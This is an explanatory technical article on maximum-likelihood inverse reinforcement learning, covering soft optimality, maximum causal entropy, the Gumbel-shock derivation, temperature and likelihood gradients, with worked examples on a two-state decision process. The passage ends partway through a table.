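# Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning by gradient descent from fully observed demonstrations

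## What does inverse reinforcement learning recover, and from what data?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, and the agent acts to collect a high total. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function first, and an algorithm then finds behaviour that scores well, usually by trial and error. This suits chess, where a win, a draw and a loss have obvious scores. For many everyday tasks, nobody knows what reward function to write. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, which they take from Christiano and colleagues (2017).

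Driving raises the same difficulty. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) describe a designer who wants a car to merge onto a busy freeway. The designer might give +1 for an action that narrows the speed difference to the neighbouring car and −1 for one that widens it. This reward covers matching the speed of the traffic but not keeping a safe gap to the cars ahead and behind, and each such addition requires more tuning by hand. Recordings of drivers who merge without trouble already exist, so the designer can try to infer the trade-offs from them instead.

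Imitation learning skips the reward and copies what the drivers do. The usual argument for estimating the reward first is that it carries over to new conditions. If the road surface changes, the drivers' old actions may be wrong even though their preferences still hold. The evidence for this is decent but mixed. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, report a 2013 comparison by Piot and colleagues. Estimating the reward first clearly improved the imitation when the reward was simple or the environment changed, but made it worse when the reward was complicated and the environment stayed the same.

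Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s, calling it dynamic discrete choice, mostly to predict how people would react to a policy that no government has tried. In one study that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then computed what the same people would do under lower taxes. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a route preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

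### The decision process

Most work in the field describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines the finite-horizon version, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a horizon (the number of decisions before the process stops), a transition model, and a reward function. The transition model, T(s' | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Many authors add a discount factor that shrinks later rewards, but over a short horizon one can leave it out and count every time step equally.

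A small process with two states, A and B, is enough to see the parts at work. The agent starts in A, makes two decisions, and ends in a last state where it has nothing left to decide. In either state it can "stay" or "move". Staying always works. Moving out of B always works too, but moving out of A succeeds only four times in five:

| State | Action | Probability that A comes next | Probability that B comes next |
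|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | 0 |
| A | move | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | stay | 0 | 1 |
| B | move | 1 | 0 |

The agent earns a reward of θ for each time step it spends in B, including the last, and nothing for time in A. It prefers to be in B if θ is positive and to avoid B if θ is negative.

A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. When the horizon is finite, the policy may also depend on the time, because an action that is useful with ten decisions left can be pointless with one left. In the two-state process, three numbers specify the policy: the probability of "move" in A at the first decision, in A at the second, and in B at the second.

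A trajectory is one complete run, s0, a0, s1, a1 and so on to the last state. A demonstration is a trajectory that an observer has recorded. To get the probability of a trajectory, one multiplies the probability of the start by an action probability and a transition probability for every step. With two decisions this gives

P(trajectory) = P(s0) · π0(a0 | s0) · T(s1 | s0, a0) · π1(a1 | s1) · T(s2 | s1, a1),

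where π0 and π1 stand for the policy at the first and second decision. Suppose the observer has recorded two demonstrations, (A, move, B, stay, B) and (A, stay, A, move, B). An agent that flipped a fair coin at each decision would produce the run that begins with "move" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2. The run that begins with "stay" comes out the same, at 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. The process allows eight different trajectories, and the other six share the remaining 0.6.

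Searching over every possible reward function is infeasible in all but very small processes, so most authors restrict the form. They usually make the reward linear in features, which are measurable properties of a state (or of a state and action together), such as the steepness of a road or the distance to the next car. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features, and only the weights, the reward parameters θ, are unknown. In the helicopter work that Arora and Doshi cite as an early success, weights on 24 features represented an expert pilot's preferences. The two-state process has a single feature, which is 1 in B and 0 in A, so θ is a single number. If the agent cares about something that none of the features measures, no choice of weights can express it.

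When the reward is linear in the features, an agent's behaviour affects its total reward only through the sum of the features it collects. A policy's expected feature counts are the average sums it collects from a given state onwards. The coin-flipping agent is in B with probability 0.4 after its first decision and 0.44 after its second, so its expected count from the start is 0.84 and its expected reward is 0.84θ. One demonstration has two time steps in B and the other has one, an average of 1.5. Gleave and Toyer point out that a policy whose expected feature counts equal the demonstrator's also earns the same expected reward under the true weights, even if those weights remain unknown.

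### The inverse problem

Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. As Adams and colleagues restate it, the task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of the information that reached the agent, and a model of the environment. Russell offered no algorithm, but Ng and Russell (2000) gave three in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, all for a demonstrator that behaves optimally.

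The observer knows the states, actions and transition model of the Markov decision process, but not the reward, and has some evidence of how the agent acts. This division has barely changed since. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still starts from a known transition function, an unknown reward and a set of expert trajectories. In the two-state process, the observer has the transition table and the two demonstrations, and tries to recover θ.

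The transition model describes how the environment responds and also represents what the agent believes about it. Economists call the assumption that these beliefs are correct "rational expectations", and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption. An agent who wrongly thought that "move" from A nearly always fails might stay in A despite liking B. An observer who assumed the agent's beliefs were correct would then attribute this choice to a low θ.

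Inverse reinforcement learning can recover either a probability distribution over the reward parameters θ, as Bayesian methods do, or a point estimate, a single best value of θ, as maximum likelihood does. Many different rewards can fit the same behaviour, so "best" must be defined by a stated criterion.

### Four kinds of data

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, divide the earlier literature into four settings according to what evidence an outside observer has of how the agent acts.

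The most informative kind of data is a known policy, which gives the observer the action probabilities for every state, including states the agent never entered while being watched. Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms require this. A known policy is convenient for theory, but Arora and Doshi remark that a complete policy is usually unavailable in practice, while recorded behaviour is much easier to obtain.

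The next kind of data is noise-free observations of states and actions, or full observation. The observer has a finite number of demonstrations, and the record of each contains every state and action without error. The two sequences from the two-state process are data of this kind. They give much less information than the policy would, since they contain only one decision made in B and only two made in A at the start, one each way. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski call this probably the most common formulation in the literature and list more than a dozen papers that use it. In their view, its advantage is that the probability of the data splits into separate factors, one for each recorded transition. Arora and Doshi include the same condition in their formal definition of the problem, which requires all trajectories to be "perfectly observed".

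In the third setting the observer has only feature expectations, the feature totals averaged over the runs. For the two demonstrations, this is the single number 1.5. An observer with a full record can compute this average but can't recover the record from it. An average of 1.5 over two runs implies that one run spent two time steps in B and the other spent one, but three different trajectories spend exactly one time step in B, and the average does not distinguish between them. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski trace this setting to Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Feature expectations are enough for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm because it aims only to find a policy that performs close to the expert under the expert's own reward, and it may never recover that reward.

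Finally, the observer may have probabilistic observations of the states. For the middle time step, a camera in fog might yield "B with probability 0.9, A with probability 0.1" and no information about the action. According to Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, the general approach is to estimate from such data how often the agent visited each state, turn these frequencies into feature expectations, and continue with standard methods. They treat both feature expectations and uncertain states as incomplete versions of the underlying trajectories, and records can also be incomplete in other ways.

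### Maximum likelihood and gradient descent

Maximum likelihood estimates an unknown number by choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads seven times in ten tosses. If the probability of heads is p, the probability of that exact sequence is p⁷(1 − p)³. Viewed as a function of p with the data held fixed, this is the likelihood. It is about 0.00098 for a fair coin and 0.0022 for p = 0.7, so p = 0.7 makes the sequence more than twice as probable. People usually maximize the logarithm, here 7 log p + 3 log(1 − p), because it turns a long product into a sum and peaks at the same p. Its slope, 7/p − 3/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.7, where the likelihood is highest. This does not mean that the coin's bias is probably 0.7, since many other values fit ten tosses almost as well.

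For the coin, a line of algebra finds the peak. Where algebra fails, gradient descent can approach the best value in small steps. It minimizes the negative of the log-likelihood by computing the slope at the current guess and moving a little way downhill. For the coin, write p = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so that x can be any number while p stays between 0 and 1. The slope of the negative log-likelihood with respect to x is then 10p − 7, the expected number of heads minus the observed number. Start at x = 0, where p is 0.5 and the slope is −2. With a step size of 0.2, the next guess is x = 0.4, where p is 0.60. Two more steps give p = 0.65 and p = 0.67. The steps shrink as the slope flattens, and p converges to 0.7. A much larger step size could overshoot the minimum and make the guesses jump back and forth across it. With several unknowns, the slope becomes a gradient, a list with one slope for each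 parameter, and each step updates all the parameters at once.

Fitting a reward follows the same pattern, with recorded actions in place of tosses and θ in place of x. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the objective this way, as the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy for a given θ assigns to the demonstrated actions. In the two-state process, the sum has four terms: "move" in A and then "stay" in B from one demonstration, and "stay" in A and then "move" in A from the other. In the coin example, a formula turned x into a probability of heads. Fitting the reward requires a formula that turns θ into a probability for each of these four actions, which has to come from an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses.

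## Why is the demonstrator assumed to be softly optimal?

Under the simplest assumption, that the demonstrator always takes the best action, the demonstration (A, stay, A, move, B) in the two-state process has probability zero for every θ except 0. If θ is positive, the best plan is to move when in A and stay when in B, so the first action is wrong. If θ is negative, the best plan is to stay when in A and move when in B, so the second action is wrong. If θ = 0, all actions are equally good, and optimality does not determine their probabilities.

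If a perfectly optimal demonstrator broke ties with a fair coin, a single odd run would decide the estimate. With ninety-nine copies of (A, move, B, stay, B) and one of (A, stay, A, move, B), every θ other than 0 has a likelihood of zero, so the best fit is an agent that doesn't care about B. Gradient descent would also fail, since the likelihood has zero slope on both sides of θ = 0.

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, ran into this problem with the records of Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. In a model where only mileage matters, the optimal policy replaces an engine once its mileage passes a fixed threshold, so the predicted probability of replacement jumps from 0 to 1 at that point. Zurcher actually replaced engines at mileages from 82,400 to 387,300. The same mismatch arises in most decision problems of this type,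 because the optimal action is a fixed function of the state and real records never follow such a function exactly, whatever the parameters.

Adding a random error to the predicted action would remove the zero probabilities. Rust rejects this as internally inconsistent because the agent would plan as if it were going to act optimally, then randomly fail to do so. Some methods accept this inconsistency and randomize over ordinary optimal values. A consistent model must include the randomness in the planning problem, so that the value of a future state reflects how the agent will behave there.

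### Soft values and the policy they give

Ordinary planning works backwards from the end. The value of a state is the value of its best action, and the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. Soft planning makes one change to this. It replaces the maximum over actions with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials:

V(s) = log Σa exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = r(s) + Σs' T(s' | s, a) · Vnext(s')

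Here r(s) is the reward for being in s, Vnext is the soft value one time step later, and the logarithm is the natural one. In the last state there is nothing to decide, so V is just the reward there. The softly optimal policy takes each action with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

These probabilities add up to 1 because exp V is the sum of exp Q over all actions. Every action has a positive probability, better actions are more probable, and tied actions are equally probable.

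For the two-state process with θ = 1, the last state is worth 0 if it is A and 1 if it is B. At the second decision, an agent in A gets 0 from "stay" and an expected 0.8 from "move", so the soft value of A is log(exp 0 + exp 0.8) = 1.171. An agent in B gets 1 for the current time step and another 1 if it stays, so "stay" is worth 2, "move" is worth 1, and the soft value of B is log(exp 2 + exp 1) = 2.313. At the first decision, "stay" leads to A for certain and is worth 1.171, while "move" is worth 0.2 × 1.171 + 0.8 × 2.313 = 2.085.

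| Decision | State | Q of "stay" | Q of "move" | Soft value | Probability of "stay" | Probability of "move" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.171 | 0.310 | 0.690 |
| Second | B | 2 | 1 | 2.313 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| First | A | 1.171 | 2.085 | 2.422 | 0.286 | 0.714 |

Under soft optimality, the opening "stay" that strict optimality ruled out has a probability of 0.286. An observer who sees it should lower the estimate of θ somewhat, but the estimate can still be positive.

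The soft value of a state always exceeds the value of its best action, by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. With two actions, the excess is at most log 2, or 0.693. For A at the second decision, it is 1.171 − 0.8 = 0.371. The meaning of this excess depends on how one justifies the model.

With a finite horizon, a single backward pass gives the exact answer. An infinite horizon has no last step, so one instead multiplies Vnext by a discount factor γ below 1, starts with any guess for Q, and applies the two equations repeatedly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that this converges. Suppose two guesses for Q differ by at most Δ. Their exponentials then differ by at most a factor of exp Δ, so the logarithms of the sums differ by at most Δ. Averaging over next states can't increase the gap, and discounting shrinks it to at most γΔ. Such a map is called a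 contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any initial guess. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to less than 1 percent of its initial size.

### First derivation: maximum causal entropy

Two different lines of reasoning lead to the log-sum-exp. The one more common in machine learning starts from what the observer doesn't know. Suppose the observer knows only that an agent in the two-state process spends 1.5 time steps in B on average. Many policies produce that average. One agent moves at the first decision with probability 0.729 and after that always takes the best action for reaching B or staying there. Another always moves out of A, but stays in B with a probability of only 0.675. Both have an expected count of 1.5, so the observer can't use it to choose between them.

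Under the principle of maximum entropy, one chooses the most uncertain distribution that agrees with what one knows, so as not to build in preferences for which there is no evidence. The entropy of a distribution is the average of −log p over its outcomes, which is 0 for a certain outcome and 0.693 for a fair coin. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, apply the principle to an agent's decisions. Their causal entropy is the expected sum, over all decisions, of the entropy of the agent's action given what it knows at that moment:

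H(π) = E[−log π0(a0 | s0) − log π1(a1 | s1) − …].

The two policies above have causal entropies of 0.58 and 0.50. The highest causal entropy of any policy with a count of 1.5 is 0.80. The policy that reaches it moves out of A with probability 0.86 at the first decision and 0.83 at the second, and stays in B with probability 0.88. It is the softly optimal policy for θ = 1.96.

To see why the answer is softly optimal, attach a multiplier θ to the requirement that the feature counts match, as one does in any constrained optimization. Maximizing entropy under the constraint then becomes maximizing

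E[total of θ · features] + H(π),

and the multipliers play the part of reward weights. One can solve this backwards. In each state the agent needs action probabilities p(a) that maximize Σa p(a) Q(a) − Σa p(a) log p(a). Setting the derivative to zero, with the p(a) required to sum to 1, makes log p(a) equal to Q(a) minus a constant. So p(a) is proportional to exp Q(a), and the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1 is V = log Σa exp Q(a). Substituting these probabilities back in, the maximum itself also comes out as V. The soft value is therefore expected reward plus entropy. For A at the second decision, the two parts are 0.552 and 0.619, which add up to 1.171.

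The derivation assumes that the reward is linear in the features, that the observer knows the transition model, and that some policy that gives every action a positive probability can match the required feature counts in expectation. The last condition can fail. Two runs of (A, move, B, stay, B) would have an average feature count of 2, but because "move" sometimes fails, no policy in this process has an expected count above 1.76.

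Ziebart and colleagues justify choosing the most uncertain policy with a guarantee about prediction. They score a forecast by its log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the agent then took. The maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss over all agents whose behaviour has the known feature counts. In the example, its expected loss is 0.80 for every agent with an expected count of 1.5. Predicting with the first of the two policies above would give a lower loss if the agent followed that policy, but an infinite loss if the agent followed the second, because the first gives "move" in B a probability of zero. The guarantee doesn't require the agent to care about entropy.

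Causal entropy conditions each action only on the past and present, because an agent cannot use information it does not have yet. Older maximum entropy models for sequences condition each action on the whole sequence of states, including later ones. In the two-state process, seeing that B follows A removes all doubt about the action, since only "move" leads from A to B, but the agent had not yet seen B when it chose.

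Ziebart and colleagues also tested the model on imperfect demonstrations in a helicopter simulator. They added noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller and recorded five runs of 100 time steps. Maximum margin planning, an earlier method that looks for costs under which the demonstrations are better than all alternatives, produced a poor controller because no cost function made a trajectory with the demonstrated features optimal. The controller learned with maximum causal entropy achieved a lower true cost than the noisy demonstrations. This supports the soft model when demonstrations are not strictly optimal, but the test favoured it because the simulated errors were random noise around an optimal policy.

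### Second derivation: private shocks

In the other derivation, which comes from economics, the agent makes no mistakes. Before each decision, it sees a shock ε(a) for each action, which is added to the action's value Q(a) and hidden from the observer. For example, Zurcher might have heard an odd engine noise that isn't in the mileage records. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q(a) + ε(a). Given the shocks, its choice is fully determined, but it looks random to the observer, who can't see them.

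The choice probabilities depend on how the shocks are distributed. Rust uses the extreme value, or Gumbel, distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. In its basic form the probability that a shock is below x is exp(−exp(−x)). If the shocks are independent, the probability that every Q(a) + ε(a) is below x is a product of such terms:

Πa exp(−exp(Q(a) − x)) = exp(−S · exp(−x)), where S = Σa exp Q(a).

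The right-hand side is again a Gumbel distribution, shifted by log S. The expected value of the highest total is therefore log S plus the mean of a single shock. If the shocks have mean zero, this is the soft value, V = log Σa exp Q(a). A similar integral gives the probability that action a has the highest total, which is exp Q(a) / S, or exp(Q(a) − V).

In state A at the second decision, the value of "move" is 0.8 higher than that of "stay". The agent stays only if its shock for "stay" exceeds its shock for "move" by more than 0.8. For two independent Gumbel shocks, this happens with probability 0.310, as in the table. The amount by which the soft value exceeds the value of the best action is now the agent's expected gain from seeing the shocks before choosing.

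This derivation doesn't need the principle of maximum entropy, but it requires the unobserved shocks to add to the reward, be independent across actions, and follow the Gumbel distribution. Rust's conditional independence assumption, which he calls strong, also requires that today's shocks be linked to tomorrow's only through the observed state, and that the shocks don't affect which state comes next. A driver who avoids a certain street every day because of an old quarrel violates this assumption, since the same hidden reason affects every trip. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* covers the usual ways to relax Rust's assumptions, including allowing for permanent hidden differences between people and for shocks that persist over time or are correlated across choices. Each of these gives up some of the conditions that make the simple formula for the choice probabilities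 possible.

### One model with two explanations

Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) showed in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that fitting a reward by maximum causal entropy is equivalent to fitting it by Rust's method when the reward is linear in the features. Kang proves an equivalence between the models themselves, using two agents with the same states, actions, transition model, reward and discount factor. One agent has an entropy bonus with weight 1, and the other has independent Gumbel shocks of scale 1 and mean zero. Both agents satisfy the same equation for Q. By the contraction property, this equation has only one solution, so the agents have the same Q, the same policy, and the same probability for every sequence of states and actions. If the shocks have a different mean, all the values shift by a constant and the policy doesn't change.

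Fully observed demonstrations therefore cannot show which explanation is right, however many there are. Gleave and Toyer describe the entropy bonus as a way to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Sanghvi and colleagues use the shocks to explain actions that only seem suboptimal. When the agent with θ = 1 stays in A at the first decision, it has either given up 0.914 by mistake or had a private reason worth more than that.

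The fitted θ is the same on both accounts, but how it should be used may differ. If the deviations are mistakes, a robot that learns from the demonstrations should maximize the fitted reward rather than copy the mistakes. If they reflect private information, the demonstrator was right to deviate, and a robot without that information would do worse than the demonstrator. Only evidence from outside the record, such as the demonstrator's own explanation, could show which account is correct.

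### Temperature

Both derivations contain a scale that the equations above set to 1. In the first it is the weight λ on the entropy bonus, often called the temperature, and in the second it is the spread of the shocks. With the scale written out, the equations become

V(s) = λ log Σa exp(Q(s, a)/λ) and π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

The documentation of econirl, a software package for estimating such models, also writes the scale explicitly, as σ. A temperature near zero makes the agent almost strictly optimal, and a very high one makes it choose almost at random. With θ = 1, the probability that the agent in A moves at the second decision is 0.9997 when λ = 0.1 and 0.52 when λ = 10.

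Multiplying all rewards and the temperature by the same number does not change the policy. For example, an agent with θ = 1 and λ = 0.1 behaves like one with θ = 10 and λ = 1. Only the ratio θ/λ can therefore be inferred from the demonstrations, and fixing λ at 1 is a choice of units. A large fitted θ may mean that the demonstrator values B highly or that it chooses with little randomness, and the model cannot distinguish between the two.

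Fixing one temperature for all states does restrict the agent's behavior, however, because only the gap between action values then determines how often it takes the worse action. In the example, the gap at the second decision is 0.8 in A and 1 in B, so the agent takes the worse action with probability 0.310 in A and 0.269 in B. A demonstrator who is careful at some points and careless at others does not fit this assumption if the gap is the same at both.

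### The earlier model of whole trajectories

Two years before the causal version, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had applied the entropy principle to whole trajectories instead of single decisions. If the dynamics are deterministic, their model is

P(trajectory) = exp(total reward) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(total reward) over all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a trajectory e times as likely.

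For deterministic dynamics, this is equivalent to the softly optimal policy, as Gleave and Toyer prove. When each action leads to a known next state s', Q(s, a) − V(s) equals r(s) + Vnext(s') − V(s). Multiplying the action probabilities along a trajectory adds these exponents, and every soft value between the first and the last cancels. This leaves the total reward minus the soft value of the starting state, so Z = exp V(s0). If "move" from A always succeeded in the two-state process, both models would give it a probability of 0.731 at the first decision.

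For stochastic dynamics, Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper multiplies exp(total reward) by the transition probabilities along the trajectory and normalizes again. They present this as an approximation for cases where random transitions have little effect on behaviour. Their application met that condition because they modelled the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers on a road network where each turn leads to a known road.

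In the two-state process at θ = 1, the approximation gives "move" a probability of 0.722 as the first action, close to the softly optimal policy's 0.714. But of the trajectories that begin with "move", it puts 92 percent in B at the next time step, although the transition table allows only 80 percent. Trajectories through B have higher reward, and the exponential raises their probability even where the outcome depends on chance and not on the agent. Gleave and Toyer explain this by moving the transition probabilities into the exponent, where each becomes an added log T. A lucky outcome with probability 1/2 then lowers the exponent by log 2, or 0.693, and the modelled agent can choose that outcome by accepting the reduction.

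The consequence is a preference for risk. Gleave and Toyer illustrate it with a process called RiskyPath, which they simplified from Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). An agent can take a safe two-step route to a goal worth 1, or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a disaster worth −100 otherwise. Without discounting, the softly optimal agent values the safe route at 1 and the shortcut at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5, so it takes the shortcut with probability about 10⁻²².

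In the trajectory-level model, the safe route has weight exp(1) = 2.718 and the shortcut has weight 0.5 × exp(1) + 0.5 × exp(−100) = 1.359, so the modelled agent takes the shortcut one time in three. Making the disaster worse barely changes this, because its weight is already close to zero. Discounting can even make the shortcut more likely than the safe route, because the safe route reaches the goal one step later. If the first step's reward counts in full and the second's is multiplied by γ, this happens for any γ below 0.31.

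An observer inferring a reward makes the opposite error. Suppose a demonstrator takes the safe route in all of a thousand demonstrations. No penalty on the disaster, however large, can raise the model's probability for the safe route above two thirds. If the reward of the halfway point on that route is also unknown, the best fit will make it high, and the observer will conclude that the demonstrator likes being there when it is only being cautious.

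Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that the original argument for the stochastic version was heuristic and gave a more rigorous one. They showed that the model is the distribution over trajectories closest to the dynamics among those that match the demonstrated features. Closeness is defined by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. But the search covers every distribution over trajectories, including those no policy could produce, so the derivation does not remove the preference for risk.

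## How are the likelihood and its gradient computed?

For each value of θ, the probability of a fully observed demonstration is the product of its start probability, its action probabilities under the softly optimal policy, and its transition probabilities.

The two demonstrations from the two-state process are the move-first run, (A, move, B, stay, B), and the stay-first run, (A, stay, A, move, B). At θ = 1, the move-first run has probability 0.714 × 0.8 × 0.731 × 1 = 0.417, and the stay-first run has probability 0.286 × 1 × 0.690 × 0.8 = 0.158.

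### Only the action probabilities depend on θ

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum of three parts:

log P(demonstration; θ) = log P(s0) + Σt log T(st+1 | st, at) + Σt log πt(at | st; θ).

The start and the transitions belong to the environment. The factor 0.8 for a successful move out of A is the same whatever the agent wants, so log 0.8 shifts the whole curve by a constant and has no effect on where it peaks. Sanghvi and colleagues use this to replace the full log-likelihood with the sum of log π(a | s; θ) over all recorded decisions. For the two runs, it takes these values:

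| θ | "move" in A, first decision | "stay" in B | "stay" in A, first decision | "move" in A, second decision | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −2.773 |
| 1 | −0.337 | −0.313 | −1.251 | −0.371 | −2.272 |
| 2 | −0.143 | −0.127 | −2.017 | −0.184 | −2.471 |

Three of the four actions become more probable as θ rises, while the opening "stay" in A becomes less probable. Without that "stay", the best θ would be infinite.

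A record that contains an impossible step, such as (A, stay, B), has probability zero for every θ, but the sum without the transition terms is still finite. Anyone who drops those terms therefore has to check separately that the transition model allows every recorded step.

### Where the transition model still enters

Although the log T terms are gone, π still depends on the transition model. The Q value of "move" in A averages the soft values of A and B with weights 0.2 and 0.8, so a different transition table gives different action probabilities for the same θ. If "move" from A succeeded only 40 percent of the time, the best fit to the same two runs would be θ = 1.70 instead of 1.16, because an agent must value B more to attempt a move that usually fails.

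This dependence separates the method from behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded actions by supervised learning and ignores the transition model. For the two runs, cloning sets the probability of "move" in A to 0.5 at the first decision and 1 at the second, and the probability of "stay" in B to 1. It gives the four recorded actions a joint probability of 0.25, while no θ gives them more than 0.104. Cloning fits better because it adjusts three probabilities independently, while the reward model has one parameter.

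The reward model has an advantage over the cloned policy when the environment changes. If the success rate of "move" from A fell to 10 percent, an agent with θ = 1.16 would move from A at the second decision 53 percent of the time, down from 72 percent, while the cloned policy would still move every time.

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) also reports that cloning did badly with little data, in tests on simulated robots. With one expert run of a hopping robot, the cloned policy scored 20, the policy trained on a maximum-likelihood reward scored about 3,090, and the expert scored 3,593. But the comparison favours the reward method because it also had a million steps of practice in the simulator.

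Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that cloning is equivalent to fitting a reward with no useful restriction on its form. If a policy π gives every action a positive probability, the reward for taking action a in state s can be set to log π(a | s). The soft value at the last decision is then the logarithm of the sum of the action probabilities, which is log 1 = 0. The same calculation, repeated backwards, gives 0 for every earlier soft value, so π is the softly optimal policy for this reward. A reward built from a few features rules out most such solutions, because it links the agent's choices in different states in a way that depends on the transition model.

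### The gradient of a soft value

Since log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), we can find the gradient of the log-likelihood by differentiating the soft values with respect to θ. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) gives the derivation below.

Differentiating V(s) = log Σa exp Q(s, a) gives a weighted average of the gradients of Q. The weight on each action is exp Q(s, a) divided by exp V(s), which is the probability of that action:

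∇V(s) = Σa π(a | s) · ∇Q(s, a).

Let f(s) be the list of features of state s, so that the reward is θ · f(s). Differentiating the equation for Q then gives

∇Q(s, a) = f(s) + Σs' T(s' | s, a) · ∇Vnext(s').

In the last state, V is just the reward, so its gradient is f(s). In every earlier state, the gradient is the features of that state plus the average gradient at the next state, where the average follows the policy and the transition model. The expected feature counts obey exactly the same rule. Writing F(s) for the expected feature counts from s onwards, including s itself,

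∇V(s) = F(s).

Changing θ also changes the policy, but the gradient has no separate term for this because the softly optimal policy already maximizes expected reward plus entropy, so a small change in policy has no first-order effect on the value. For example, at θ = 1, the soft value of A at the start is 2.422 and F is 1.225. Raising θ to 1.01 should raise the soft value by about 0.012, and recomputing it gives 2.434.

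The gradient of Q has a similar meaning. It is the expected feature count for an agent that is in s, takes action a, and follows the policy afterwards. For θ = 1:

| Decision | State | Expected count if the agent stays | Expected count if the agent moves | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.552 |
| Second | B | 2 | 1 | 1.731 |
| First | A | 0.552 | 1.495 | 1.225 |

Each F is the average of the two counts to its left, weighted by the action probabilities. For A at the first decision, this is 0.286 × 0.552 + 0.714 × 1.495 = 1.225.

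### The gradient of a demonstration

Subtracting the gradient of V from the gradient of Q gives the contribution of one recorded decision:

∇log π(a | s) = f(s) + Σs' T(s' | s, a) · Fnext(s') − F(s).

This is the expected feature count after the agent has chosen a, minus the expected count before it chose. If the chosen action leads to more time in B than the policy's average, the contribution is positive and θ should rise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write the gradient as a sum of such differences, which they call feature advantages.

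In the move-first run, the opening "move" contributes 1.495 − 1.225 = 0.270 and the "stay" in B contributes 2 − 1.731 = 0.269, so the gradient is 0.539. In the stay-first run, the opening "stay" contributes 0.552 − 1.225 = −0.673 and the later "move" contributes 0.8 − 0.552 = 0.248, so the gradient is −0.425. The sum over both runs is 0.114, so the log-likelihood is still rising slowly at θ = 1.

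If the demonstrator follows the softly optimal policy for some θ, the contributions at that θ average to zero in every state. At the first decision in A, for example, "move" contributes 0.270 with probability 0.714 and "stay" contributes −0.673 with probability 0.286, so the average is zero. With many demonstrations, the average gradient at the true θ is close to zero.

### The correction for luck

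Many papers give a simpler formula, the observed features minus the expected ones. To compare it with the exact gradient, add the features of the last state to the sum and subtract F of the last state. The two are equal, so the sum does not change. Rearranging the terms then gives

gradient = observed feature counts − F(s0) + Σt [Σs' T(s' | st, at) · F(s') − F(st+1)],

where F inside the brackets refers to the time step after the decision. Each bracket compares the average F over all the states that could have come next with F of the state that did come next.

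For the move-first run, the observed count is 2 and F(s0) is 1.225, a difference of 0.775. The opening "move" could have failed, so the expected count from the next state onwards changed from 1.495 before the outcome to 1.731 after the success, and the bracket is 1.495 − 1.731 = −0.236. The "stay" in B had only one possible outcome, so it adds nothing. The total is 0.775 − 0.236 = 0.539, as before.

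Shah and colleagues explain that the demonstrator did not know which state would come next when it chose the action. But the observed feature counts include full credit for the state that followed. The bracket subtracts the part of this credit due to luck, or adds some back if the outcome was unlucky.

The stay-first run shows the effect most clearly because its uncertain move comes last. Suppose that move had failed and the run had ended in A. The demonstrator would have made exactly the same choices in the same states, so the log-likelihood would be the same for every θ:

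| Outcome of the last move | Observed count | Observed count minus F(s0) | Correction | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
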